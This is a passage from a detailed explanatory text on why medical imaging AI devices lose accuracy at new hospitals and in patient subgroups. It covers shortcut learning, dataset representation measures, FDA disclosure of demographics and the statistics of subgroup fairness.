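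The divergence d can be estimated from unlabelled images by training a classifier to tell the two populations apart. It is small if the classifier can't do so and rises to 2 if the classifier makes no mistakes, in which case the bound exceeds 100%. In their study of pneumonia classifiers, Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it misclassified only 12 of 22,062 NIH images and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. If the pneumonia model belongs to a class that can make the same distinction, ½d is about 0.999, and the bound allows almost any error rate.

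The actual loss was much smaller. The Mount Sinai model's AUC fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH, and the NIH model's fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The bound is so loose because it must hold for every classifier in H, including those that rely entirely on differences between the hospitals.

Because d is estimated from a finite sample, the bound must also include an allowance for sampling error. This allowance grows with the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are. For a very simple class with a VC dimension of 10, and 10,000 unlabelled patients from each population, the published formula gives an allowance of about 0.57 at 95% confidence, which alone exceeds the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss. Modern networks are far more flexible, so the theorem shows what a guarantee depends on but can't give a usable error bound for a medical device.

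### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data without being a sign of the disease. It may be a printed letter, a type of scanner or the way a patient sits. A model that relies on one can do well on new patients from the same hospitals and badly elsewhere.

A model can use the hospital where an X-ray was taken as a shortcut. When Zech and colleagues trained one model to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH, its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals together, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone. Most of the patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most of those without it came from NIH, so a model could rank many pairs of patients correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. On X-rays from Indiana, which supplied no training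 data, the jointly trained model's AUC was 0.815.

The researchers then tested this explanation by building five training sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from Mount Sinai, half from NIH, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, AUC was 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The experiment is convincing evidence that the imbalance inflated the internal score, but weaker evidence that it reduced performance in Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced model, 0.552 to 0.730 for the other).

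Training and testing at one hospital does not avoid the problem. A network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one set of images with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the type of X-ray machine was somewhat predictive of the diagnosis.

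The COVID-19 pandemic produced more extreme cases, because hurried researchers took X-rays of sick and healthy patients from different collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced a typical model of the period. Its data combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from an online collection of journal figures and other web images with 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

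On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the model lost half of its predictive performance. Training on the Spanish data and testing on the other set also produced a large drop, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Simpler models did no better. The gap also did not close when the researchers counted an external X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in labelling is an unlikely explanation.

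To find out what the model was using, the researchers swapped the small left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 in the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 in the positive image. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. These figures come from one pair of images, so they show that a marker can dominate a prediction but not how often this happened.

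A high internal score can be a sign that a model will do poorly on outside data. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2022) compared networks trained on a single source with networks trained on combined collections. The single-source networks had a positive predictive value of 0.65 to 0.72 internally and 0.58 to 0.82 on other datasets. The combined-collection networks reached 0.94 to 1.00 internally but only 0.10 to 0.61 on other datasets. A company choosing by internal score would have picked the networks that generally did worse on outside data.

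Developers can search their data for shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a detector can separate positive from negative patients, a model could exploit the same difference. The detectors found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A clean result applies only to the shortcuts developers tested for; a sharpness detector, for example, would miss a left-right marker.

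The problem continued after the pandemic. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four large public collections and tested them on the other three. They used only the standard back-to-front view, to remove one well-known difference between collections. Performance still fell substantially, most clearly in F1 and in the area under the precision-recall curve. Both measures depend on prevalence, so some of the fall may reflect different disease rates rather than worse recognition. But the images also differed enough for a separate network to identify their source collection almost perfectly, as in 2018.

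Rafferty and Rajan also found that labelling errors can make a model appear to fail. Software had extracted most of the labels from written reports, and two radiologists disagreed with many of the labels they checked. In one case the report said there was nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the software recorded pneumonia. If two collections contain different labelling mistakes, a model's measured accuracy can be lower on one even though it reads the images in both equally well.

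The gap between hospitals still appears in newer work on three-dimensional scans. One chest CT classifier in *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (2026) had an average AUC of 0.888 on data from its home collection and 0.817 on scans from an external hospital. This drop of 0.071 falls between the two that Zech and colleagues measured between NIH and Mount Sinai, but the tasks are too different to show a trend.

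### Patients whose disease looks unfamiliar

A model can also fail without relying on a shortcut, because its training data has too few examples of how a disease looks in some patients. Skin photographs are the standard example. Public collections contain mostly light skin, and redness and pigment look different on dark skin.

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset to measure the effect (*Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, 2022). It contains 656 photographs of lesions from 570 patients, with a biopsy result for each lesion. They matched patients with the lightest and darkest skin on age, sex and type of diagnosis, so that a difference in accuracy would not simply reflect different diseases. They then ran three existing algorithms that classify lesions as malignant or benign.

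The three AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.72 on light skin and from 0.50 (chance) to 0.57 on dark skin. Further training on some of the new photographs closed the gap, which suggests that the missing examples were a large part of the cause. Dermatologists reading the photographs also did worse on dark skin, which can affect training data because many collections use a dermatologist's opinion of a photograph as the label.

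Skin tone accounts for only part of the failure. The algorithms had scored roughly 0.9 in their original tests, so most of the drop occurred even on light skin. The dataset contains many uncommon diseases and includes only lesions that worried a doctor enough to biopsy, which excludes the easy cases. The 2026 results in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* fit this explanation, since unfamiliar conditions reduced accuracy far more than differences in skin tone did. A company that adds photographs of dark skin but keeps the same short list of diseases would fix only the smaller problem.

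### Changes in patients and in care

Models that read hospital records have a further problem, because the records describe what doctors did as well as how ill the patient was. A blood test appears in the record only if someone ordered it, for example, so a hospital with different habits would produce different inputs from the same patients.

The best-known failure is the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records company Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and supplied it to hundreds of American hospitals. The FDA had not cleared it, so its failure is not evidence about the quality of the FDA's review, but the problem could affect any device with similar inputs.

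*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (about 7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

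The study showed that the advertised accuracy did not hold at Michigan, but it could not separate the effect of different patients from the effects of different clinical practice or a different definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes to identify sepsis, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria, so the two accuracy figures partly measure different things. The study also covered only one university hospital system.

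Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded every prediction that a warning system made for 212 patients in an intensive care unit in Bern. The predicted risk fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under two hours to over 22 hours, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. At a hospital that tests less often, the same system would probably give lower scores to equally sick patients, which would reduce its sensitivity at a fixed threshold.

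The researchers also found that laboratory testing increased after the system raised an alert. A device can therefore change the clinical practice that produces its inputs, and a study of stored records will not show this effect. In another of their projects, a model that predicts whether patients in New York will keep their appointments became less accurate during severe weather. That model isn't diagnostic, but its drop in accuracy shows that conditions of use can change within days at a site where a model has been working well.

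A similar loss can occur within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from the same institution. AUC was 0.76 on the set used for development and 0.67 on the other, which extended almost a year later, to January 2022. The circulating variants and the share of vaccinated patients changed during that year, but the two scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause of the drop.

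### Slides from other laboratories

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which a laboratory stains with dyes and often scans. The shade of the stain and the make of the scanner differ between hospitals, even when the tissue is the same. This is a change in image acquisition, and pathology is a good place to check whether larger models can handle it.

Many recent systems in this field begin with a foundation model, a large network that developers train on huge numbers of images without targeting a particular diagnosis. The network turns each image into a long list of numbers. A developer then trains a small classifier on those numbers for one task, such as identifying a type of cancer. Developers hope that training the network on slides from many laboratories will make it insensitive to differences between the laboratories.

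*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten publicly available models and found that all of them strongly encoded the hospital a slide came from. The numbers a model produced to represent a slide predicted the hospital better than they predicted the type of cancer. The study's robustness index compares the influence of biology with that of the hospital, and is above 1 when biology dominates. Only one model, Virchow2, exceeded 1, and only slightly.

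The hospital information encoded in the models also affected diagnoses. When classifiers built on these models named the wrong cancer, the errors traced back to images of other cancers from the same hospital, which the model had represented as similar. If one laboratory supplies most of the examples of a rare tumour, a classifier may give that diagnosis to common tumours from the same laboratory because they are stained the same way.

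A larger comparison by Kömen and colleagues, which *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises, covered 20 foundation models. Their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. More data therefore seems to improve robustness, but the larger datasets may also come from a wider variety of laboratories, and a correlation across 20 models can't separate the two effects.

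The same researchers tried to remove the hospital's influence by adjusting the slides' colours to a common standard and applying a statistical correction to the numbers that the models produced. Even together, these steps did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals. A complete correction may be impossible where hospital and disease are correlated in the data, since removing everything that identifies a cancer centre could also remove signs of the cancers that only it treats.

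For chest X-rays, too, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcut learning is not confined to particular network designs and that more data does not necessarily help. For example, when Zech and colleagues trained a joint model, adding a second hospital gave it more images but also a new shortcut for predicting the diagnosis.

### Models that transferred

Some models keep their accuracy in new places. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) tested an X-ray model on later patients from the health system where it was developed and on three external datasets with different patients and a different mix of scanner manufacturers. The AUC was 0.82 in the original health system and 0.81, 0.82 and 0.79 on the external datasets.

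The threshold also transferred, which is a harder test. With the threshold fixed at 0.7 at every site, sensitivity was 0.51 at the development site and 0.52, 0.50 and 0.45 at the others. The edema classifier, by contrast, kept its AUC at Stanford but lost nearly all its sensitivity. Still, the COVID-19 model missed about half the cases at every site, so a hospital would have known from the development-site result that it was a poor way to rule out the disease.

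The choice of external data probably helped the result. The three external datasets were the ones in which the shortcut detectors found no difference in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative patients' X-rays. The result is therefore good evidence about carefully curated X-rays from similar health systems, but weaker evidence about films that a clinic photographs with a phone.

Zech and colleagues also found no significant loss when they tested their single-hospital models in Indiana. The NIH model's AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.725, and the Mount Sinai model's from 0.802 to 0.756. But the Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real decline. The confidence interval for the Mount Sinai model in Indiana ran from 0.674 to 0.838, which includes both a serious loss and a modest gain.

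Even a large, successful external test doesn't show why the model succeeded. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If very ill patients have their X-rays taken from front to back at every hospital in the test, a model can use the direction of the beam as a sign of disease and pass at all of them. It would then fail at a field hospital that takes every X-ray from front to back.

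## Measuring which patients the data represent

A company can look for gaps in its data before running a model on them by comparing the patients in the data with those who ought to be there. Representation bias means that part of the intended-use population is missing or underrepresented. If a group has few patients in the data, the model has little to learn from in training, and the company has little evidence in testing of how well the model works for that group. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) cites an algorithm for detecting kidney injury that performed worse for women because of a sex imbalance in its training data.

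### Whom to compare the data with

Suppose 35,000 of a region's million residents are over 80. A disease affects 6% of them and 1.6% of everyone younger, so 2,100 older people and 15,440 younger people have it. People over 80 are then 3.5% of the residents but 12% of the patients with the disease. *Participation of Older Adults in Clinical Trials for New Drug Applications* (2022) used the same method for several conditions, multiplying the share of each age group that has the condition by the census count for that group.

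A company's device looks for this disease on scans. Doctors refer frail people for scans less often, so only 6% of the patients they send are over 80. The company's test set contains 2,000 patients, and 60 of them (3%) are over 80. Whether that is enough depends on the comparison:

| Comparison population | Share over 80 | Test set's share ÷ this share |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 3.5% | 0.86 |
| Patients with the disease | 12% | 0.25 |
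| Patients who will have the scan | 6% | 0.50 |

Residents are the right comparison only for a device that screens everybody, though a company that wanted a flattering figure would choose them. Sensitivity depends on sick patients, so the company should compare the sick patients in its test set with the sick patients who will have the scan. For specificity, it should make the same comparison among healthy people. Few companies will have such exact figures, and the closest population with published numbers is often patients with the disease.

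*An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* used US insurance claims to estimate that Black patients make up 22.9% of people with the most common form of glaucoma. Black people are about 14% of US residents, so a test set that matched the US population would have only about 60% of the Black patients needed to match the people with the disease. But insurance claims leave out people who haven't been diagnosed, and a screening device is largely for them.

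### The participation-to-prevalence ratio

The middle row of the table gives a measure that researchers use to check enrolment in clinical trials:

participation-to-prevalence ratio = group's share of the data ÷ group's share of patients with the disease

A ratio of 1 means that the shares match. *Underrepresentation of women in cardiovascular disease clinical trials* counts ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 as adequate, so the ratio of 0.25 for people over 80 is far below the adequate range. The range is a convention, and a ratio of 0.8 doesn't correspond to any particular level of accuracy.

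Treatment trials usually enrol only people who have the disease, whereas a diagnostic test set also contains healthy people. A company should therefore calculate the ratio among only the patients who have the disease (the positive cases). If 200 of the 2,000 patients are positive and six of those 200 are over 80, the share is again 3% and the ratio is still 0.25. If more or fewer than six were over 80, the ratio among positive cases would differ from the ratio for the whole test set.

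Some researchers subtract the shares instead of dividing them, as *Quantifying Sex Bias in Clinical Studies at Scale With Automated Data Extraction* does. For people over 80, the difference is 3% of the test set minus 12% of patients, or −9 percentage points. If women were 54% of patients and 45% of the test set, the difference would also be −9 points, but the ratio would be 0.83, inside the adequate band. Subtraction can also make the underrepresentation of a small group look minor. A group that is 1% of patients and missing from the data has a difference of only −1 point.

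The same study calculated women's share both by averaging the shares in individual studies and by pooling all the participants. The choice also matters for a test set from several hospitals. Suppose one large hospital supplies 1,800 of the 2,000 patients, including 18 over 80, and two small hospitals each supply 100, including 21 over 80. The average of the three hospitals' shares is 14%, which seems adequate compared with 12%, but the pooled share is 3%. Also, 42 of the 60 patients over 80 come from the small hospitals, so a peculiarity of the scanners there could be mistaken for an effect of age.

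### Shares and counts

Suppose the device detects all six positive cases among people over 80. Its measured sensitivity in that group is 100%, but six cases can't show much. When a device detects all n positive cases, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is:

lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

If a device detects all six cases in a test, the lower limit of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 54%. A device that detects only 54% of such patients would still find all six in about one test out of 40.

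A better ratio doesn't necessarily solve this problem. A group that makes up 1% of patients and 1% of the test set has a ratio of 1, but if that amounts to 20 people, the test set contains only two positive cases at the same rate of disease. If the device detects both, the lower limit is 16%. In an archive of 200,000 patients, of whom only 1% are over 80, the ratio for that group is 0.08, but the archive holds 2,000 older people and about 200 positive cases. If the device detected all of those, the lower limit would be 98%.

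A company should report the ratio along with the number of positive and negative cases in each group. The ratio shows whether an overall result mixes the groups in the right proportions. The number of positive cases determines how precisely anyone can estimate sensitivity within a group, and the number of negative cases does the same for specificity.

The share also limits how much bad news an overall figure can hide. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, use this formula:

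lowest possible sensitivity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ group's share

Walston and colleagues calculate how low sensitivity could be in a single group for Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial chest X-ray product whose published sensitivities average 84%. Women made up 47% of patients on average, so the product's sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group with a 14% share, such as Asian patients in a typical dataset, it could be zero. In the example with people over 80, the device could miss all six positive cases and still have an overall sensitivity of 97%. These figures are arithmetical limits, not estimates of how any product performs. The calculation also requires the group's share of positive cases. Walston and colleagues use its share of all patients, which is the same only if the disease is equally common in every group.

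### When to oversample a small group

Suppose the company can afford a new test set with 200 positive cases. If their ages match those of patients with the disease, 24 will be over 80, and the lower confidence limit for sensitivity in that group can't exceed 86% even if the device detects every case. If the company instead recruits 100 positive patients over 80 and 100 younger ones, the limit for the older group can reach 96%.

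The company then has to undo the oversampling when it calculates the overall figure. If sensitivity is 80% in people over 80 and 92% in younger people, the overall sensitivity is:

0.12 × 80% + 0.88 × 92% = 90.6%

Counting detections across all 200 cases would give a sensitivity of 86%, which applies to a population where half the patients with the disease are over 80. The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise. If sensitivity is similar in the two groups, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 127 cases sampled in proportion to each group's share of patients with the disease.

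Despite that drawback, oversampling is better when the company wants to make a claim about the small group or has a medical reason to think that accuracy differs there. Proportional sampling is better when only the overall figure matters. Either way, the additional patients have to be new ones. Developers sometimes "oversample" training data by copying the records of a rare group, but copying six patients' records 16 times still provides data on only six patients. A hundred patients from one geriatric ward are also less informative than a hundred from many hospitals.

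### Comparing whole distributions

A ratio describes one group at a time. To compare all the age bands at once, a company can use a distance between distributions. Suppose the bands look like this:

| Age | Patients with the disease | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 40% | 49% |
| 60 to 80 | 48% | 48% |
| Over 80 | 12% | 3% |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

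½ × (9% + 0% + 9%) = 9%

To make the two distributions match, the company would have to replace 9% of the test patients with patients from other bands. If the device is equally accurate within each band in both populations, its overall accuracy can differ between them by at most nine percentage points. This is a strong assumption, because accuracy within a band could differ if one population has milder disease or is imaged with a different scanner.

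Banks use a second measure, the population stability index, to check whether the applicants for credit have changed. It adds up this quantity over the bands:

(test share − population share) × ln(test share ÷ population share)

Here the index is 0.14. By a common rule of thumb in banking, a value below 0.1 is a small change and one above 0.25 is a large change. But the index depends on how the analyst draws the age bands. If the company merges the two older bands into "60 and over", the index falls from 0.14 to 0.03, so the mismatch goes from moderate to small even though the patients are the same. If a band is empty in the test set, the index is infinite, which gives analysts a reason to merge bands where a group is missing.

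A dataset can also represent each trait well separately but lack some combinations of traits. Suppose half of a dataset's patients are women and half are over 60, but all the women are under 60. Both shares might match the intended-use population, yet the data contain no women over 60.

A company can measure coverage as the share of the intended-use population whose combination of traits has at least a minimum number of positive cases in the data, such as ten. Three age bands, two sexes, three skin-tone groups and four makes of scanner produce 72 combinations. With 200 positive cases, the average is fewer than three per combination, so coverage will be poor, and adding more traits makes it worse.

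No affordable test set can cover every combination of patient traits, so someone has to choose the ones that matter. Alderman and colleagues recommend choosing groups in advance, drawing on published evidence, clinicians and people with experience of the condition. This seems more sensible than using a fixed list of traits, because a combination that matters for a skin camera may be irrelevant to a heart monitor.

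### Missing records and unequal labels

All of these measures assume that the records are complete. Suppose a glaucoma test set has 2,000 patients, of whom 160 are recorded as Black and 600 have no recorded race. The true share of Black patients could be anywhere from 8% to 38%, depending on the missing 600. Given the estimate that 22.9% of people with glaucoma are Black, the participation-to-prevalence ratio lies between 0.35 and 1.66, so the company can't tell whether Black patients are under-represented or over-represented. Leaving out the 600 would give a share of 11.4% and a ratio of 0.50, but this is right only if race is missing equally often in every group, and Alderman and colleagues note that records are more often incomplete or wrong for underserved populations.

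Crude categories also obscure which patients a dataset represents. A dataset may put several small groups under "other", or drop patients who don't fit its categories. Countries define race and ethnicity differently, so a company that combines datasets from two countries may have to merge their categories into broader ones. In some places tribe or caste is more relevant to health than either. Alderman and colleagues recommend that patients report such traits themselves where possible, and that curators publish the share of patients recorded as "unknown" or "other".

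For a device that analyses photographs of skin, race is a poor substitute for skin tone, which varies widely within every racial group. Dermatologists often use the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types and originally described how skin burns and tans in the sun. The lighting in a photograph can change which type an annotator assigns.

The diagnoses may be less reliable for some groups. For example, hospitals might confirm pneumothorax by CT in younger patients but rely on a radiologist's reading of the X-ray in frail older ones. The X-ray readings would miss some small pneumothoraces, so the test set would record those patients as healthy. It would therefore undercount positive cases among older patients, and the cases it did include would mostly be large ones, which are easier to find, as the Tokyo test showed. The device's sensitivity in older patients could then look excellent because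 the reference standard for them was worse.

Alderman and colleagues describe a case of unequal labels. An algorithm for allocating health care used patients' past costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Adding more Black patients to the data would not have corrected this, because their labels would have had the same fault. Measuring instruments can cause similar errors. For example, pulse oximeters tend to overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin.

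A company can't calculate a ratio for a trait that nobody recorded. Few imaging archives include a patient's income, first language or disability, and people who can't get to a hospital leave no record there. A study's entry rules sometimes show who is missing. Of the 34 registered trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, almost all excluded children, and 42% of the cardiovascular trials (about five of 12) excluded pregnant women. None reported results by language. Developers can also look for clusters of patients on whom a model performs badly, but that requires labelled results and someone to work out what the patients have in common.

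### What companies disclose

Hospitals rarely have access to a company's test data, so they depend on what it publishes. In 2024 Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 692 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 1995 and 2023. According to *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, 77.9% of the summaries reported no demographic data, only 3.6% reported race or ethnicity, and 0.9% reported socioeconomic status. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered almost the same period and number of devices but put the share without demographic data at 95.5%. The difference probably comes from what each team counted as reporting, so both percentages are approximate.

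*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reports that 505 of the 903 devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024 had clinical performance studies. Of the other summaries, 218 stated that there had been no study and 180 did not state whether there had been one. Some of the devices without a study may not have needed one, such as software that only organises a radiologist's list of scans. Of the 505 studies, 145 (28.7%) gave information on sex subgroups and 117 (23.2%) on age subgroups.

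Disclosure of patient demographics may be improving. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that, of 168 devices authorised in 2024, 43.5% had summaries reporting sex and 15.5% had summaries reporting race or ethnicity. The race or ethnicity figure is up from 3.6% for earlier devices, though different reviewers made the two counts.

Journal articles give more detail about patients, but not about every trait. Walston and colleagues found 545 published studies that tested commercial radiology products. Excluding single-sex studies, 81% gave the numbers of men and women. Only 14% gave the number of patients in each age group, and 8% gave numbers by race or ethnicity.

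A company may have tested its device on a group that the FDA summary doesn't mention. Windecker and colleagues searched only the FDA's website and acknowledge that the FDA may have received data it did not publish. Among 24 devices for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, only two had external validation data in their FDA summaries, but ten had such data in journal articles, according to AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology*. Audits of summaries therefore underestimate how much testing has taken place, but they show how little a hospital can learn from the summaries about whether a device was tested on patients like its own.

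### Recommendations and legal requirements

The fullest guidance on describing health data comes from STANDING Together, an international project reported by Alderman and colleagues. It makes 29 recommendations, 18 for people who assemble datasets and 11 for those who use them. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. After three rounds of online voting, 26 participants met in Birmingham in 2023 to settle the text, and they kept an item only if at least 70% of the votes were in favour.

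Curators should describe the groups in a dataset, any groups they know to be missing, and how they recorded patients' traits. They should explain who assigned the labels and whether errors or gaps are more common in some groups. They should publish totals instead of detailed records if the records could identify or endanger patients. Developers should then report how well the dataset represents the intended-use population, test the device in the groups they chose beforehand, and look for other groups in which it performs poorly.

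The recommendations are voluntary and set no minimum ratio or number of patients. A company could follow all of them with only six positive cases among patients over 80, as long as it reported that number. A hospital could then calculate the ratio and the lower limit itself, which it can't do from most public summaries.

The US Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 provides for diversity action plans, in which companies set goals for enrolling patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity in certain clinical studies of drugs and devices. The FDA published draft guidance on the plans in June 2024 and removed it in January 2025, after an executive order against diversity programmes. AgencyIQ's *FDA begins restoring some documents following court order* reports that the agency restored the draft on 12 February 2025 after a court order. RAPS adds that the restored version carries a disclaimer.

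The law is still in place, but AgencyIQ's *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order* concludes that the FDA can't require the plans until it issues final guidance, and the document it restored is only a draft. Hundreds of companies had already submitted plans voluntarily, according to AJMC's *FDA quietly removes draft guidance on diversity in clinical trials*.

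Even a binding requirement might do little for AI devices, because the plans cover patient recruitment, while companies test many of these devices on stored scans. In the summaries that Windecker and colleagues examined, 193 studies were described as retrospective and 53 as prospective. A company could set the same goals for the scans it selects from an archive, if the archive records the relevant traits and contains enough patients who have them.

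## Measuring accuracy in each subgroup

Once a test set contains enough patients from a group, the company can measure how accurate the device is for that group. The result depends on the company's choice of groups, threshold and statistics. An analyst who makes those choices after seeing the data can often find a combination that makes the device look about equally accurate across groups.

### A subgroup analysis from start to finish

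Suppose a device detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays, and the test set includes 200 women and 200 men with the condition. Before running the device, the company writes down which groups it will compare. In its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA recommends that companies consider the user's skill and the device's configuration, as well as patients' traits, sites and equipment. The company also sets the detection threshold in advance, using data from outside the test set. This should be the threshold hospitals will use.

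The device then flags 164 of the 200 women with the disease and 180 of the 200 men with it, so its sensitivity is 82% in women and 90% in men. The company calculates specificity in the same way from the healthy women and men. If the device reports probabilities, the company also checks their calibration in each group. Many test sets contain extra positive cases from an archive, so the company must first correct for the inflated prevalence.

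The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 76% to 87% in women and 85% to 93% in men. These intervals overlap, which might suggest that there is no real difference. But the company should calculate an interval for the difference itself:

difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p is each group's sensitivity and n is its number of positive cases. The sensitivities differ by 8 percentage points, with an interval from about 1 to 15, so the gap is probably real but could be trivial or serious.

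The more groups a company compares, the more likely it is to find a gap by chance. If a device is equally accurate for everyone, ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. The gap between women and men has a p-value of about 0.02, so it would no longer count as significant.

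That correction protects the company against false alarms, but a real gap that the company dismisses is a greater danger to patients. A company could even add irrelevant groups to its plan to make every gap harder to establish. It is safer to require the company to show that each group meets a minimum. The company then needs no correction for the claim that every group passes. If one group is really below the minimum, the device can pass in every group only if it passes in that one by mistake, which has at most a 2.5% chance. But good devices will often fail. A device with an 80% chance of passing in each of ten independent groups has only an 11% chance of passing in all ten.

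Finally, the company reports the result for the worst group, with its interval and the number of positive cases. This result usually understates the group's true performance, because the lowest score is often partly due to chance. If ten groups have 50 positive cases each and the true sensitivity is 90% in all of them, the lowest measured sensitivity will average about 83%. Testing new patients from that group would show how much of the shortfall was chance.

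### Equal AUCs with unequal error rates

A company that compares only the subgroups' AUCs can overlook a large difference in their error rates. Suppose a device scores X-rays from 0 to 100 and flags scores above 45. Older patients' lungs have more harmless marks, so their scores average 10 points higher than younger patients' scores, whether or not they are sick. In each row of averages below, individual scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.

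| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of healthy patients | 30 | 40 |
| Average score of sick patients | 60 | 70 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 95% |
| Specificity | 84% | 63% |

AUC compares sick and healthy patients within a group, so adding 10 points to every score in the group doesn't change it. It therefore doesn't show that the device wrongly flags 37% of healthy older patients but only 16% of healthy younger ones. Sung and colleagues found a similar problem between older and younger women in Uganda.

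In this example, a threshold of 55 for older patients would make both error rates equal across the age groups, but a flag could still be more likely to be correct in one group than in the other.

### Why calibration and error rates can't all be equal

In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that some measures of fairness conflict whenever prevalence differs between groups. Chouldechova's argument starts from the definition of positive predictive value, rearranged:

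false positive rate = sensitivity × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value]

Suppose a device finds 90% of the sick people in each of two groups, and half of its flags in each group are correct. In the first group, 100 of 1,000 people are sick. The device flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy people, a false positive rate of 10%. In the second group, 200 of 1,000 people are sick. The device flags 180 of them and 180 of the 800 healthy people, a false positive rate of 22.5%. Because prevalence differs between the groups, no adjustment to the device can give them the same false positive rate while keeping sensitivity and predictive value the same in both, unless every flag is correct.

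Kleinberg and colleagues' version concerns probabilities instead of flags. If a score is calibrated within a group, its average over the whole group equals the prevalence:

prevalence = prevalence × average score of the sick + (1 − prevalence) × average score of the healthy

It follows that:

prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence) = average score of the healthy ÷ (1 − average score of the sick)

If the average score among sick people is the same in both groups, and so is the average among healthy people, then the right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the two groups must have equal prevalence. The only exception is a perfect score, which gives 1 to every sick person and 0 to every healthy one.

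Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this conflict in practice in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained many models to recognise normal chest X-rays, and the models with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation was weaker, at −0.45, for groups defined by both sex and race.

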